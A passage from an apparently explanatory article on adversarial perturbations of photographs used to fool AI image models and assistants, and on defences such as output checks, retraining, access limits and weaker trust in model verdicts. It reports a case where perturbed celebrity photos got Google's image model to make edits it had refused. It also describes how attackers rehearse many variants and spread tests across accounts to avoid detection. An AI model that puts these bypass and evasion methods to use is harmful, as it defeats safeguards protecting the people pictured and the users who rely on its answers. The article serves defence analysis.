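**Checking the output** suits image generators. Google's image model refused to edit photographs of celebrities and politicians, but accepted 86 of 100 requests after researchers perturbed the photographs to resemble AI-generated faces. In a sample they inspected, most of the edited pictures clearly showed the real person. The perturbation had misled the part of the system that decides whether to proceed, but not the part that generates the picture. A separate check of the finished picture would therefore have a good chance of recognising the face, because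 the generator has redrawn it and probably lost the perturbation. This check doesn't work for written answers, because they contain no picture to examine.

**Giving the model's verdict less weight** covers the most cases but is the hardest to bring about. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how widely an assistant's judgements spread, label them as open to manipulation, and circulate retractions of any that prove false. Platforms can also stop treating the lack of a refusal from a model as evidence that a picture is acceptable. These steps would slow a false claim that needs a large audience, such as one about the moon landing. They would do less for someone who asks about one photograph and acts on the answer the same evening. People also get used to warnings that appear under every reply when most replies are correct.

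### The attacker who rehearses

Attackers who test their pictures in private can try many versions against any safeguard that only lowers the chance of success. Zhang and colleagues imagine a defence that stops 95% of attempts. An attacker would then need 45 independent versions for a 90% chance that at least one works, or more if the versions tend to fail together.

Raff and colleagues suggest making access harder, for instance by requiring a credit card, and retraining models regularly so that prepared attacks stop working. Retraining helps against a seller whose altered photograph has to work for months, but a post on X only has to work on the day it appears. A platform could also look for attackers testing altered images, since it is unusual for one account to ask about dozens of nearly identical mushroom photographs. Attackers can avoid this by spreading the tests over several accounts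 or using another company's model as a rough guide.

Rehearsing an attack helps much less against safeguards that the attacker can't run in advance. Someone posting a photograph can find out what Grok will say about it, but not whether the next reader knows mushrooms or whether a shopper will look up the boots on the manufacturer's website. An attacker also can't forge a camera's signature by trying more versions of an image. Altered photographs can't satisfy a requirement for text evidence of a product claim either, because they don't change the product's description. A similar rule for the forager's assistant would be never to declare a wild mushroom safe to eat from a photograph, however sure it is of the species. That rule would also protect people from the model's ordinary mistakes, but the assistant would have to refuse a question that it could often answer correctly.
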